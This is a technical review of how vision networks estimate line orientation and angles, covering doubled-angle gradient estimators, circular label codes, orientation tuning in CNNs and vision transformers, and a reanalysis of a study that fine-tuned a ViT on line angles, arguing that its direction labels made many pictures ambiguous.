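# Shortcut cues when vision models estimate angles and other geometric quantities

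## What it takes to estimate an angle, and what counts as a shortcut

Angle estimation in computer vision means recovering from an image a quantity such as the tilt of a line, the opening between two lines, the slant of a surface away from the viewer, or the time on a clock face. Fingerprint matching, photo straightening, and detectors that fit rotated boxes around objects all depend on it. For decades engineers wrote the formulas by hand. Neural networks instead learn the task from images labeled with the correct angle, but they are not forced to use the geometry. If the steeper lines in a training set also happen to be longer, a network can score well by measuring length, which is then a shortcut. But a network whose answers change with length has not necessarily taken a shortcut, because the tilt of a long line is easier to measure than the tilt of a short one.

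### Orientation, direction and the angle between two lines

A line without an arrowhead has an *orientation*, which repeats every 180 degrees because a half turn leaves the line looking the same. An arrow or a clock hand has a *direction*, which repeats only every 360 degrees because one end is the tip. For example, with angles measured counter-clockwise from the horizontal, 30 and 210 degrees are the same orientation but opposite directions.

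Ordinary arithmetic can give wrong answers for quantities that repeat, such as the orientation of a line. *Perceived vertical and eye level as one orientation process* (Shavit, 2026), which models how tilted lines bias people's sense of upright, gives the standard example. Lines at 1 and 179 degrees are nearly parallel, but their average is 90 degrees, and a line at that angle is nearly perpendicular to both.

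The angle between two undirected lines is the smaller difference between their orientations, so it never exceeds 90 degrees. Two arms that leave a common corner, as in a triangle, have directions, so the angle between them can be as large as 180 degrees. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the angle in either case. A model that works from the geometry has to measure the orientation of each line and compare the two, so errors in both measurements affect its answer.

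### CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, often three to seven pixels wide, across the image. Each filter responds wherever its pattern of light and dark occurs. Later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones, so their units cover increasingly large areas of the image. A final layer turns the result into a class or a number such as an angle.

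A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that includes a code for its position. Layers of attention then mix information between patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. This lets a single attention layer combine evidence about a line's tilt from distant parts of the image.

A vision-language model (VLM) connects a vision encoder, usually a ViT, to a language model. The language model receives the encoder's output along with the words of a question and writes its answer as text, giving an angle in digits. Errors in the angle can arise in the encoder or later, as its output is turned into digits.

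### An estimator that uses only the geometry

Finding the orientation of a line needs no learning. The usual starting point is the image gradient, which at each pixel is an arrow pointing towards increasing brightness, with a horizontal component $I_x$ and a vertical component $I_y$. At the edges of a line, this arrow points across the line. Averaging the arrows fails because those on opposite sides of the line point in opposite directions and cancel, although they indicate the same orientation. *Systematic Methods for the Computation of the Directional Fields and Singular Points of Fingerprints* (Bazen and Gerez, 2002) explains this problem for fingerprint ridges.

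The remedy is to double every angle before averaging. Opposite arrows then point the same way and reinforce each other, while perpendicular arrows cancel. The version that Bazen and Gerez use also squares each arrow's length, so that strong edges count for more. Both operations together amount to squaring a complex number:

$$(I_x + i\,I_y)^2 = (I_x^2 - I_y^2) + i\,(2 I_x I_y)$$

Summing over a neighbourhood, halving the angle of the sum and adding a quarter turn, because the gradient runs across the line and not along it, gives the line's orientation:

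$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{atan2}\!\Big(2\textstyle\sum I_x I_y,\ \sum (I_x^2 - I_y^2)\Big) + 90^\circ$$

Here atan2 is an arctangent that uses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. Dube (2009), in *An Iterative Fingerprint Enhancement Algorithm Based on Accurate Determination of Orientation Flow*, prints the formula with a plain arctangent and without the quarter turn. A plain arctangent gives the same result when both signs are flipped, so the angle can be off by 180 degrees, which becomes 90 degrees after halving.

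For a line at 30 degrees, the gradient points to 120 degrees on one side and 300 degrees on the other. If each gradient has length 1, both sides give $2I_xI_y = -0.87$ and $I_x^2 - I_y^2 = -0.5$. The sums over both sides are $-1.73$ and $-1$, for which atan2 returns $-120$ degrees. Halving that gives $-60$, and adding 90 gives the line's angle, 30 degrees.

According to *Note on the Construction of Structure Tensor* (Bigun and Alonso-Fernandez, 2025), three groups introduced this method independently in 1987. Some used the complex form above, and others used the structure tensor, a small matrix of gradient products whose main axis gives the same answer. A CNN may be able to do something similar, since small filters can compute gradients and trained networks contain units that respond to particular orientations.

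Other properties of the line have little effect on the formula's result. Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient and multiplies both sums by four, so their ratio is unchanged. A longer line adds the same kind of term to both sums. Moving the line within the neighbourhood has no effect. Width matters only because it sets the length of the line's ends, whose gradients point along the line and counteract those of the sides. For a clean rectangle $L$ pixels long and $w$ pixels wide, the sides outweigh the ends and the estimated orientation stays exact as long as $L$ exceeds $w$.

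The rectangle's proportions do affect how well defined the answer is. Bazen and Gerez measure this with the *coherence*, the length of the summed doubled-angle arrow divided by the total length of its parts, which is 1 when all gradients agree and 0 when they spread evenly over all orientations. For the rectangle it is $(L-w)/(L+w)$: 0.82 for a line of 20 by 2 pixels, 0.33 for a bar of 20 by 10, and zero for a square, which has no single orientation. Low coherence makes the estimate more sensitive to noise, which pooling over more pixels helps to counter. *Mapping-Based Image Diffusion* (2026) compares the structure tensor with a related method that lacks the final averaging step. It finds the structure tensor more accurate once the noise exceeds a standard deviation of 20, and attributes this to the averaging.

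Shavit derives the general case for two lines in one neighbourhood, where the pooled orientation is the pair's mean orientation plus a pull towards the stronger line. If the lines are 60 degrees apart and equally strong, the estimate falls halfway between them. If one line counts twice as much, for instance because its length is doubled, the estimate moves 15 degrees towards it. This pull cannot be a shortcut, because no training set is involved. It comes from measuring two lines as though they were one, and measuring each line separately removes it.

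### Label codes and the wrap-around

A network trained to estimate angles needs numerical labels, and the way the angles are written as numbers, the *label code*, can itself cause errors. The obvious code for a direction is a single number from 0 to 360. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026), which compares methods for detecting how far a photograph has turned from upright, points out that 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, although their labels differ by 358. Under a squared-error penalty, a network that answers 1 when the label is 359 receives a penalty of 358² = 128,164 instead of the 4 that matches its actual error. If the two directions are equally likely given the image, the answer with the smallest expected penalty is 180, which points the opposite way.

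Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, describe the fault as a discontinuity. A tiny turn past zero makes the label jump from one end of its range to the other, but networks normally compute continuous functions, which can only approximate that jump. For rotations in the plane, they instead represent the label as two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, which change smoothly as the angle passes zero. At test time, atan2 converts the two outputs back into an angle.

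This repair is incomplete for an undirected line. The codes for 1 and 179 degrees are roughly (1.00, 0.02) and (−1.00, 0.02), on opposite sides of the circle, although the lines nearly coincide. Doubling the angle fixes this, as it did for the gradients. The codes $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ give (1.00, 0.03) and (1.00, −0.03), and decoding takes half the arctangent. The same reasoning extends to other symmetries. *Fourier Series Coder* (2026), a method for detecting rotated objects, treats rectangles as repeating every 180 degrees and squares every 90, and adds a component at twice the frequency for squares.

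How much the code matters depends on whether the labels cross the seam. In a test on three-dimensional rotations, Zhou and colleagues report mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher for discontinuous codes, with some errors above 170 degrees even after training had converged. *IP-GNO* (2026) describes a network that estimates the state of electrical grids, including voltage angles. Its mean error was about the same with sine and cosine (0.075 degrees) as with the plain angle (0.071 degrees). The voltage angles in those grids probably stayed well away from 180 degrees.

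Besides using the sine and cosine, a designer can fix the problem by keeping the single number and computing the penalty the short way round the circle, or by dividing the circle into bins and treating the angle as a class. Woehrer tried five such methods on sixteen network architectures. On the smaller of two datasets, the binned methods had the lowest error for thirteen of the architectures. Networks that used bins with an ordinary classification penalty failed to train on some runs, because that penalty treats a miss by one bin the same as a miss by a hundred. Spreading each label over the neighbouring bins, including those across the point where the circle wraps around, fixed this.

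A bad label code causes large errors near the seam for lines of any length, width or colour. An experimenter who happened to test short lines near the seam and long lines elsewhere could easily mistake these errors for evidence of a shortcut based on length.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In a toy example, they train a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new images with the same arrangement, but performs at chance when the researchers control for location.

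A network could have solved the training set with at least three rules, based on different cues: the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, stresses that location and shape are both valid solutions given that training set, so there is no reason to expect a network to share the human preference for shape. A test set from the same source, however large, cannot reveal which rule the network uses.

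Geirhos and colleagues call the rule the shortcut and the property behind it a shortcut feature. For angles, it is more convenient to use the word for the property: a *shortcut* is a property that predicts the right answer in the training data without determining it, and that the model relies on. If colour correlates with orientation in the training set, only a test of the trained model can show whether it relies on colour. Architecture also affects which shortcuts are possible. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut in the toy example, because it applies the same filters everywhere. A ViT receives the position of each patch as part of its input, so it could use location.

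Woehrer makes training data by rotating upright photographs by a known angle and cropping them to a rectangle, which removes the black corners that would reveal the rotation. The cropped pictures still contain a shortcut, because JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid that rotates with the picture. The grid's tilt gives the angle up to a multiple of 90 degrees, so a network needs the picture's content only to choose among four possible angles. On the larger dataset, the networks with binned outputs learned to use the grid, while those with continuous outputs largely did not. Woehrer suppresses the shortcut by compressing each training picture again after the rotation, which adds an upright grid over the tilted one. Under that protocol, his best model has a mean error of 3.76 degrees, compared with 6.09 for the strongest earlier model on the same test views.

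This shortcut is itself geometric, because a network that uses the grid still measures an orientation correctly, but it is the orientation of the wrong thing. Evidence that a network responds to the tilt of edges therefore does not show that it answers the question for the intended reason.

### Three ways that length, width or colour can matter

A property such as length can act as a shortcut and change a model's answers if it was correlated with the angle in training. It can also change the answers by affecting *evidence strength*, the amount of information about the angle that the image contains. Or the model may not have been trained on the property's test value. For example, a network trained on lines one to four pixels wide may fail at ten pixels because its filters were not trained on lines that wide, even if width was unrelated to the angle in training.

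The evidence case allows an exact calculation. Take a nearly horizontal line $L$ pixels long, with one measured height per pixel column, each off by an independent random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Fit a straight line by least squares. The variance of the fitted slope is $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of squared distances of the columns from their centre, and for $L$ evenly spaced columns that sum is $L(L^2-1)/12$, or about $L^3/12$. With errors of one pixel, the standard error of the angle is therefore

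$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{12/L^3}\ \text{radians}$$

This gives 6.3 degrees for a line of 10 pixels, 2.2 degrees at 20, 0.6 at 50 and 0.2 at 100. The cube arises because a longer line has more points and they are spread further apart, so a one-pixel error tilts the fit less. The same calculation holds for a line at any tilt if the errors are measured perpendicular to it. Lower contrast increases $\sigma$ because a faint edge is harder to locate. Colour matters as evidence only through its effect on the contrast with the background.

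One pixel of noise is an overestimate for a clean, computer-drawn line. If rounding to the pixel grid is the only source of error and behaves like random error, $\sigma$ is about 0.29 pixels, and the angle of the 20-pixel line can in principle be estimated to about 0.6 degrees. A lack of information in the image therefore can't explain a model's 10-degree error on such a line.

Weaker evidence widens the spread of an estimator's answers but need not move their average. Püspöki, Fageot and colleagues prove that their estimator for the rotation of a pattern in Gaussian noise is unbiased, meaning that its answers centre on the true angle. A shortcut instead relies on an image property that went with certain angles in training, and it pulls the answers towards those angles. This suggests a first diagnostic, which is to hold the angle fixed, change the property, and measure the average and spread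 of the answers separately. A shift in the average would point to a shortcut rather than weaker evidence, which mainly widens the spread.

Suppose every training line is at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and its length in pixels is its angle plus 20, so a line at 40 degrees is always 60 pixels long. The test lines are all at 40 degrees, with one pixel of noise. For simplicity, assume that a model that mixes cues measures length exactly and takes a weighted average.

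| What the model uses | Answers for a 20-pixel line | Answers for a 60-pixel line | Answers for a 100-pixel line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | average 40°, spread 2.2° | average 40°, spread 0.4° | average 40°, spread 0.2° |
| Length only | 0° | 40° | 80° |
| Three quarters geometry, one quarter length | average 30°, spread 1.7° | average 40°, spread 0.3° | average 50°, spread 0.1° |

At 60 pixels, the length paired with 40 degrees in training, all three models are right on average, so an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the difference between them. The mixed model's answers also have a smaller spread than the purely geometric model's at every length, because its second cue has no noise. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence that a model uses the geometry. The averages should account for angles wrapping around, which for undirected lines means averaging doubled angles. They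 also need enough images. With a spread of 2.2 degrees, the average of 100 answers is uncertain by about 0.2 degrees, which is precise enough to detect a shift of 10 degrees but not one of 0.1 degrees.

The diagnostic is only a first check, because a network that lacks evidence may also fall back on angles that were common in training. It works even less well for unfamiliar values, which can shift the average, widen the spread or do both. If the network uses a shortcut, its answers should also move in a predictable direction. In the example, longer lines must push them up and shorter lines must push them down. If width varied independently of the angle throughout training, it could not have served as a shortcut, so a failure at a width of ten pixels points to unfamiliarity.

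Experimenters use a few standard tools to separate these cases. *Controlled stimuli* are generated images in which the experimenter sets each property separately, so that length can change while angle, width and colour stay fixed. A *cue conflict* is a test image in which two properties that agreed in training imply different answers, like the 100-pixel line at 40 degrees. Another example, discussed by Geirhos and colleagues, is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, which shows that texture outweighs shape. *Held-out values* are values of a property, such as certain line widths, that the experimenter uses only at test. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to predict the angle. If it succeeds on new images, the activations contain the angle in an accessible form, but the network may not use it for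 its answer.

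## Orientation-tuned units inside trained networks

A network that works out an angle from the geometry needs units that respond to orientation. A *unit* is a single number, one of the network's activations, such as the output of one filter at one place in the image. Neuroscientists find orientation-sensitive cells in the visual cortex by showing an animal striped patterns and recording which cells respond. Researchers can use the same method on a neural network and record every unit exactly.

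### How to find an orientation-tuned unit

The usual test image is a *grating*, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Besides its orientation, a grating has a *spatial frequency* (the number of light-dark cycles across the image) and a *phase* (the position of the stripes). Researchers usually fade the grating out towards the edges, because the straight border of a square image would add horizontal and vertical lines. A grating with a Gaussian fade is called a *Gabor patch*.

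The network receives gratings at many orientations, each in several phases. With only one phase per orientation, a unit that just measures the brightness at one spot would seem to respond to orientation, because turning a grating also moves its stripes. Averaging over phases removes this effect. Studies differ in how they handle spatial frequency. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of network models of the mouse visual cortex, averages over it too. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, instead pick the frequency at which each unit is most selective. This finds units that respond only to broad or only to narrow stripes, but it also makes every unit look more selective.

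The result is a *tuning curve*, the unit's response as a function of orientation, and its peak is the unit's preferred orientation. Mohan and colleagues measure the strength of the preference with an orientation selectivity index:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the response at orientation $\theta_k$ minus the unit's weakest response. The angles are doubled for the same reason as with image gradients, and the index has the same form as gradient coherence. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single orientation, 0.5 for a cosine-shaped tuning curve, and 0 for a unit that responds equally to two perpendicular orientations. The *half-width* measures how sharp the tuning is, as the angle from the peak at which the response has fallen halfway to its minimum. It is 45 degrees for the cosine curve.

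Because the formula subtracts the weakest response, a unit that varies between 100 and 101 gets the same index as one that varies between 0 and 1. A high index shows that orientation affects the unit in an orderly way, but the effect may be small.

To measure how finely a whole layer distinguishes orientations, researchers use *Fisher information*. For a unit with average response $f(\theta)$, and variance $v(\theta)$ among images of the same orientation, it is

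$$I(\theta) = \frac{f'(\theta)^2}{v(\theta)}$$

Suppose a unit's average response rises by 0.5 per degree and its responses have a standard deviation of 2. Its information is then 0.0625, and the best possible standard error is $1/\sqrt{0.0625}$, or 4 degrees. Information adds up across independent units, so sixteen such units reduce this error to 1 degree. A unit gives the most information on the flanks of its tuning curve and none about small changes around its preferred orientation, where the curve peaks and its slope is zero.

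### The oblique effect follows the training images

People and many animals detect a small tilt more easily near horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals, which is called the *oblique effect*. Experience could be the cause. Horizontal and vertical edges are the most common ones in photographs, and *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* finds that human sensitivity, in behaviour and in the early visual cortex, resembles that distribution. In a network, the pixel grid could also be the cause, because square pixels, square filters and pooling over square regions are all aligned with the horizontal and vertical, whatever the training images contain.

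In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, Henderson and Serences (2021) separated the two causes by rotating the training images. They made three versions of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, rotated by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees counter-clockwise. On each version they trained four copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, to name the object in the picture. Rotating the photographs changes which edge orientations are most common but leaves the grid in place. If the grid causes the oblique effect, all the networks should be most precise near horizontal and vertical, but if the images cause it, the most precise orientations should rotate with the images.

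A soft circular mask hid the straight borders of the rotated pictures. The researchers also left out the random mirroring common in training, which would have turned edges tilted 22.5 degrees one way into edges tilted equally the other way. For the test images, they filtered photographs so that each kept only a narrow band of orientations, with random phases. Each of the four test sets had 48 images at each of 180 orientations, spaced one degree apart.

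When the training photographs were rotated, the orientations that the networks encoded most precisely rotated with them. In the deep layers, Fisher information peaked near the orientations that were most common in training. More units preferred those orientations, and these units also had the narrowest tuning. Training on rotated photographs produced biases about as strong as training on upright ones. Untrained networks with random weights weakly favored horizontal and vertical in their deepest layers, but this bias was only about a fifth as strong, and the networks did not have more units tuned to those orientations than to others.

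The information curve peaked about five degrees to either side of the common orientations and dipped at the orientations themselves, whereas human precision has a single peak. The slope term explains the dip, because many narrowly tuned units had their peaks exactly at the common orientation. But the dip contradicts a standard theory of efficient coding, which predicts that information grows with the square of an orientation's frequency. Under that theory, an orientation twice as common would have four times the information and half the error. Henderson and Serences suggest that a network trained to recognise objects may gain more from detecting common orientations than from measuring them precisely.

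How the bias develops across layers is less certain. With the filtered photographs, the first four to six layers showed little or no bias, which then grew with depth. With fine gratings of four pixels per cycle, many units in the first layer already preferred horizontal or vertical, and this changed little in later layers. The filtered photographs contained mostly coarse detail, which the small filters of the first layers may miss. Results from one kind of stimulus therefore may not apply to thin lines.

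### Why networks learn common orientations first

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found higher sensitivity near horizontal and vertical in VGG-16, ResNet18 (another CNN) and a ViT. They attribute this to gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A feature that occurs in many images contributes to many of these adjustments, so the network becomes sensitive to it sooner. The difference remains if training stops before the network becomes equally sensitive to rarer features.

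Their proof concerns a linear network that learns to reproduce its input image. The perfect solution copies every pixel and favours no pattern over any other, but gradient descent learns the principal components of the images (the patterns along which they vary most) one at a time, each at a rate proportional to its standard deviation. The components become equally strong only after infinite training. The researchers point out that the proof doesn't extend to nonlinear networks.

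They also tested whether an orientation's frequency affects the network's sensitivity to it, apart from its usefulness. A small nonlinear network sorted gratings into 60 bins of 3 degrees each, and some orientations occurred more often than others. They deleted labels at random, more often for the common orientations, until every orientation carried the same total information about its label. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

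A rotation experiment by Benjamin and colleagues qualifies the result of Henderson and Serences. Networks trained on images turned by 45 degrees became more sensitive at the diagonals but kept some of their extra sensitivity at horizontal and vertical. Benjamin and colleagues trace a bias of this kind to pooling over overlapping square regions, as in AlexNet, an early CNN. The training images therefore seem to cause most of the oblique effect in CNNs, with some contribution from the architecture. The evidence for a causal role of training images is weaker for transformers, because they didn't retrain the ViT on rotated images due to the computation required. An oblique effect in a fine-tuned network, such as the one claimed for a ViT trained to report line angles, could also be left over from pretraining on photographs.

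### Biased answers without a shortcut

Uneven precision can also bias a network's orientation estimates. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, added output layers to a pretrained AlexNet and trained them to report the orientation of noisy textures. Like human judgements, the estimates were shifted away from the nearest horizontal or vertical, and the shift grew as the textures became noisier. This is probably because the network represents orientations more coarsely towards the diagonals. When the evidence is ambiguous, the range of orientations that fit it extends further on the diagonal side, which pulls the estimate that way.

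This complicates the diagnostic of measuring average and spread separately, because weaker evidence also moved the average here, even though no other property was available as a shortcut. The direction of the shift still helps distinguish this bias from a shortcut. A bias away from horizontal changes sign when the line tilts the other way, whereas a length-based shortcut like the one in the earlier example would push the answers for all long lines in the same direction.

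In the same 2019 study, an early layer of VGG-16 was most sensitive to changes in the angle between two crossed lines when the angle was small, even after the researchers subtracted the sensitivity to the rotating line alone. They then trained a decoder to estimate the local orientation at each pixel and tested it on the Zöllner and Hering illusions, in which crossing lines make straight lines look tilted or bent. The decoder's errors were in the same direction as those of people, who see acute angles as too wide. Pooling two lines into one estimate has the opposite effect, drawing their orientations together.

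### Networks trained to judge tilt

The networks described so far were trained to recognise objects. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead trained small networks on tilt itself and compared them with people. Twelve participants judged whether a high-contrast Gabor patch, tilted 0.4 to 2.4 degrees away from 45 degrees, was turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. Their sensitivity rose linearly with the tilt. Another eleven judged faint patches in heavy noise, tilted 7 to 42 degrees from vertical. Their sensitivity stopped rising at about 14 degrees, even though they were right on only 69 to 79 percent of trials and so had room to improve.

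The networks had one convolutional layer followed by one to three fully connected layers, and were trained on 10,000 patches with random tilt, contrast and noise. They reproduced the linear rise for small tilts and the plateau for large ones. Increasing the tilt at first moved the average activations for the two answers further apart without changing their spread, but the distance stopped growing beyond about 7 degrees.

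The agreement is only qualitative, and the researchers tested the networks after seeing the human data. Sensitivity peaked near 7 degrees in the networks and then dipped, while in people it peaked near 14 degrees. In the fine-tilt tests, people judged clear patches around 45 degrees, while the networks judged faint, noisy ones around vertical. The result suggests that simple networks can generate hypotheses about human tilt judgements, and Green and colleagues claim little more.

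The convolutional layer has a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels, so it can't hold a set of filters tuned to different orientations. Any such tuning has to arise in the fully connected layers. A network can therefore judge tilt well without the bank of oriented filters that people often expect in its first layer.

### Orientation across the layers of vision transformers

Mohan and colleagues applied the grating method to a wide range of pretrained ViTs. They used 720 full-contrast gratings, one for each combination of 36 orientations, 4 phases and 5 spatial frequencies. They recorded activations at nine depths in each model and averaged them over the image patches.

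They use four measures. The selectivity index and the half-width describe single units. The *recruitment score* is the share of units whose index is higher than chance, which they estimate by shuffling the orientation labels. They choose the best of five frequencies for the shuffled data as well as the real data, so that choice can't create a false positive. But a network always gives the same response to the same image, so even a tiny orderly effect of orientation can pass the test. The *representational similarity score* of a layer is the correlation, across all pairs of gratings, between the difference in their activations and the difference in their orientations. It is high when orientation is the main factor in which gratings the layer represents as similar.

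In most models the similarity score rose and then fell with depth, but the depth at which it fell depended on how the model had been trained:

- DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn by matching their outputs for different crops of the same picture, kept a high score to about 60 percent of their depth.
- In AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence, the score had collapsed by 10 percent.
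- In MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer.

Model size made little difference within a family, except in AIMv2. Selective units typically had half-widths of 15 to 40 degrees, similar to those of cells in the primary visual cortex. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters most. Their comparison partly supports this, but they varied the training data separately only among contrastive models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The other objectives have only one or two model families each, so differences in training data could also contribute.

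Orientation can still be decoded from layers with low similarity scores. A linear probe trained to predict $\sin 2\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$ explained over 95 percent of their variance in every model and layer. If the errors split evenly between the two dimensions, 95 percent corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 degrees. The stimuli varied in phase and spatial frequency, but the training and test data contained the same 36 orientations.

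The battery also leaves out much of what matters for estimating the angle of a drawn line. It doesn't vary contrast or colour, and its gratings have no length. For models with 14- or 16-pixel patches, the frequency limit is five or six cycles per image, so the stripes in a 224-pixel image are at least about 18 pixels wide, far wider than a typical drawn line.

### Mental rotation needs more than orientation

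Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested whether ViTs keep enough geometric information for the harder task of deciding whether two pictures show the same object from different viewpoints or an object and its mirror image. They left the ViT unchanged and trained a small classifier on each layer's activations, with 20,000 pairs per dataset. The datasets included block figures, rotated text and realistic scenes of fruit on a table.

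A ViT trained on category labels did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from captions or from images alone. The researchers suggest that category training favors features that stay the same when the viewpoint changes, and so discards the pose. Middle layers generally did better than final ones. When both pictures showed the block figure from the same height, every model beat chance at some layer. With unrestricted viewpoints, only the largest DINOv3 model beat chance, around its 18th layer.

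MAE failed at mental rotation at every layer, although its orientation code stays the strongest at the end of the network in Mohan and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible because the similarity score concerns the tilt of flat stripes, while mental rotation depends on how the parts of a solid object are arranged. A network can represent the orientation of edges clearly without representing the relations between them, such as the angle between two lines.

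### From tuned units to answers

Orientation-tuned units show that a network represents orientation in a form that later layers could use, but not that a particular answer depends on it. VGG-16 contains thousands of these units, yet its output is the name of an object. Mohan and colleagues found selective units even in an untrained ViT, whose deep layers were more selective before training than after.

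A ViT pretrained on photographs already has orientation-tuned units. If it is then fine-tuned on lines whose length predicts their angle, fine-tuning may leave those units intact while connecting the output to length. The tuning curves, the similarity score and a linear probe could all look the same as in a network that uses the geometry. Similarly, a VLM's vision encoder may represent orientation even if the model doesn't use it to produce the digits of its answer. To find out whether a network uses its orientation signal, an experimenter has to change that signal inside the network and check whether the answer changes accordingly, or test the network with cue conflicts.

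## A vision transformer trained to report the angle of a line

Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, fine-tuned a pretrained ViT to report the angle of a single line. The model's errors depended strongly on the line's length and less on its colour and heading. Bahador concludes that length is a strong cue to the angle, and that the effects of colour and heading resemble biases in human vision.

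The rules that generated the pictures, given in the paper's appendix, suggest a different explanation. A plain line looks the same from either end, but the labels distinguish the two directions, so no network could determine the right answer from many of the pictures.

### The pictures and the network

Each picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and shows one straight line on a black background. A program picks a start point $(x_1, y_1)$, a length $L$ and an angle $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees, and draws the line to the end point

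$$x_2 = x_1 + L\cos\theta, \qquad y_2 = y_1 + L\sin\theta$$

The angle therefore gives the line a direction, although nothing in the picture shows which end is the start. The program then adds Gaussian noise to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. For each picture, it picks the noise's standard deviation at random from 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of 255.

Bahador generated four sets of 50,000 pictures, each with one more varying property than the last:

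- Set I has white lines, all 50 pixels long and 2 pixels wide.
- Set II varies the length from 20 to 100 pixels.
- Set III also varies the width from 1 to 5 pixels.
- Set IV also varies the colour, with eleven named colours such as red, teal and orange.

The model is ViT-Base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. (An attention head is one of several parallel parts of a layer, each with its own rule for mixing information between patches.) Bahador fine-tuned a copy on each set with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

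$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $W$ has 768 by 768 entries, or about 590,000. The matrices $B$ (768 by 8) and $A$ (8 by 768) together have only 12,288, so the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one.

The model has separate output layers for the angle, the coordinates of the start and end points, and the noise level. Sets II to IV add outputs for length, width and colour in turn, so each step changes the training task as well as the pictures. Every output uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic in the error up to a threshold and linear beyond it. The angle has twice the weight of the coordinates and four times that of the other properties.

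The angle label is the single number $\theta/180 - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1. This encoding has the wrap-around problem described earlier.

### The reported errors

Bahador gives median errors for groups of lines of similar length. For each noise level, the paper also reports the 75th percentile, the value that three quarters of the errors fall below.

| Set | What varies besides angle, position and noise | Median error, 20–28 pixels | Median error, 92–100 pixels | 75th percentile, range over noise levels |
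|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | nothing | – | – | 60.6°–84.5° |
| II | length | 30.0° | 1.4° | 15.2°–28.0° |
| III | length, width | 30.7° | 1.7° | nearly the same as set II |
| IV | length, width, colour | 33.5° | 2.4° | 19.1°–48.4° |

Bahador infers from the large drop between sets I and II that length is a strong, noise-resistant cue, and that predicting an angle without it is inherently hard. Width adds little by this measure, although thinner lines had larger errors. In set IV, errors rose sharply with noise.

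Across all four sets, the error was lowest at 180 degrees, which Bahador interprets as an oblique effect. Blue and purple lines had the largest mean errors, and orange and pink lines had the smallest. Bahador attributes these biases mainly to pretraining and the ViT's architecture.

### Length did not predict the angle

A line's length, width or colour can be a shortcut only if it predicts the angle in the training data. In these sets the program picks all three independently of the angle, so a 90-pixel line, for example, is as likely to point in one direction as in any other. A network given only these three properties could do no better than guess.

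Longer lines contain more evidence about their tilt. By the least-squares formula given earlier, going from 24 to 96 pixels (the middles of the shortest and longest groups) should reduce the error by a factor of 8, but the reported median errors fall by factors of 21, 18 and 14 in sets II, III and IV. With one pixel of noise, the formula gives a standard error of only 1.7 degrees for a 24-pixel line. A network may well be much less accurate than least squares, but a median error of 30 degrees suggests that something besides limited evidence adds to the error on short lines.

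### One picture with two possible labels

Suppose a picture shows a line between points P and Q. Its label is one angle if the program started at P, and that angle plus 180 degrees if it started at Q. If the program could have started at either end, both labels are equally likely and the picture is ambiguous.

The program restricts where a line can start so that the whole line stays inside the frame. In sets I and II, a line of length $L$ must start in a central square, where both coordinates are between $L$ and $223 - L$. The square's sides are $223 - 2L$ pixels long, which is 183 pixels for a 20-pixel line but only 23 pixels for a 100-pixel line. If only one end of a line lies inside the square, that end must be the start, but if both ends do, the picture doesn't show which one is the start.

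The share of ambiguous pictures follows from the ratio $r = L/(223 - 2L)$. A line at angle $\theta$ spans $L|\cos\theta|$ pixels horizontally and $L|\sin\theta|$ vertically. For a random start point in the square, the other end also lies inside with probability $(1 - r|\cos\theta|)(1 - r|\sin\theta|)$, as long as $r$ is at most 1. Over all angles, $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$ each average $2/\pi$, and their product averages $1/\pi$. The share of ambiguous pictures is therefore

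$$P = 1 - \frac{4}{\pi}\,r + \frac{r^2}{\pi}$$

The ratio reaches 1 at a length of about 74 pixels. Beyond that, only some lines near the diagonals are ambiguous, and above about 82 pixels none are.

On an ambiguous picture, the expected error is 90 degrees whatever the network answers. An answer 20 degrees from one of the two possible directions is 160 degrees from the other, and the average is 90. The lowest mean error any network could achieve is therefore 90 degrees multiplied by the fraction of pictures that are ambiguous.

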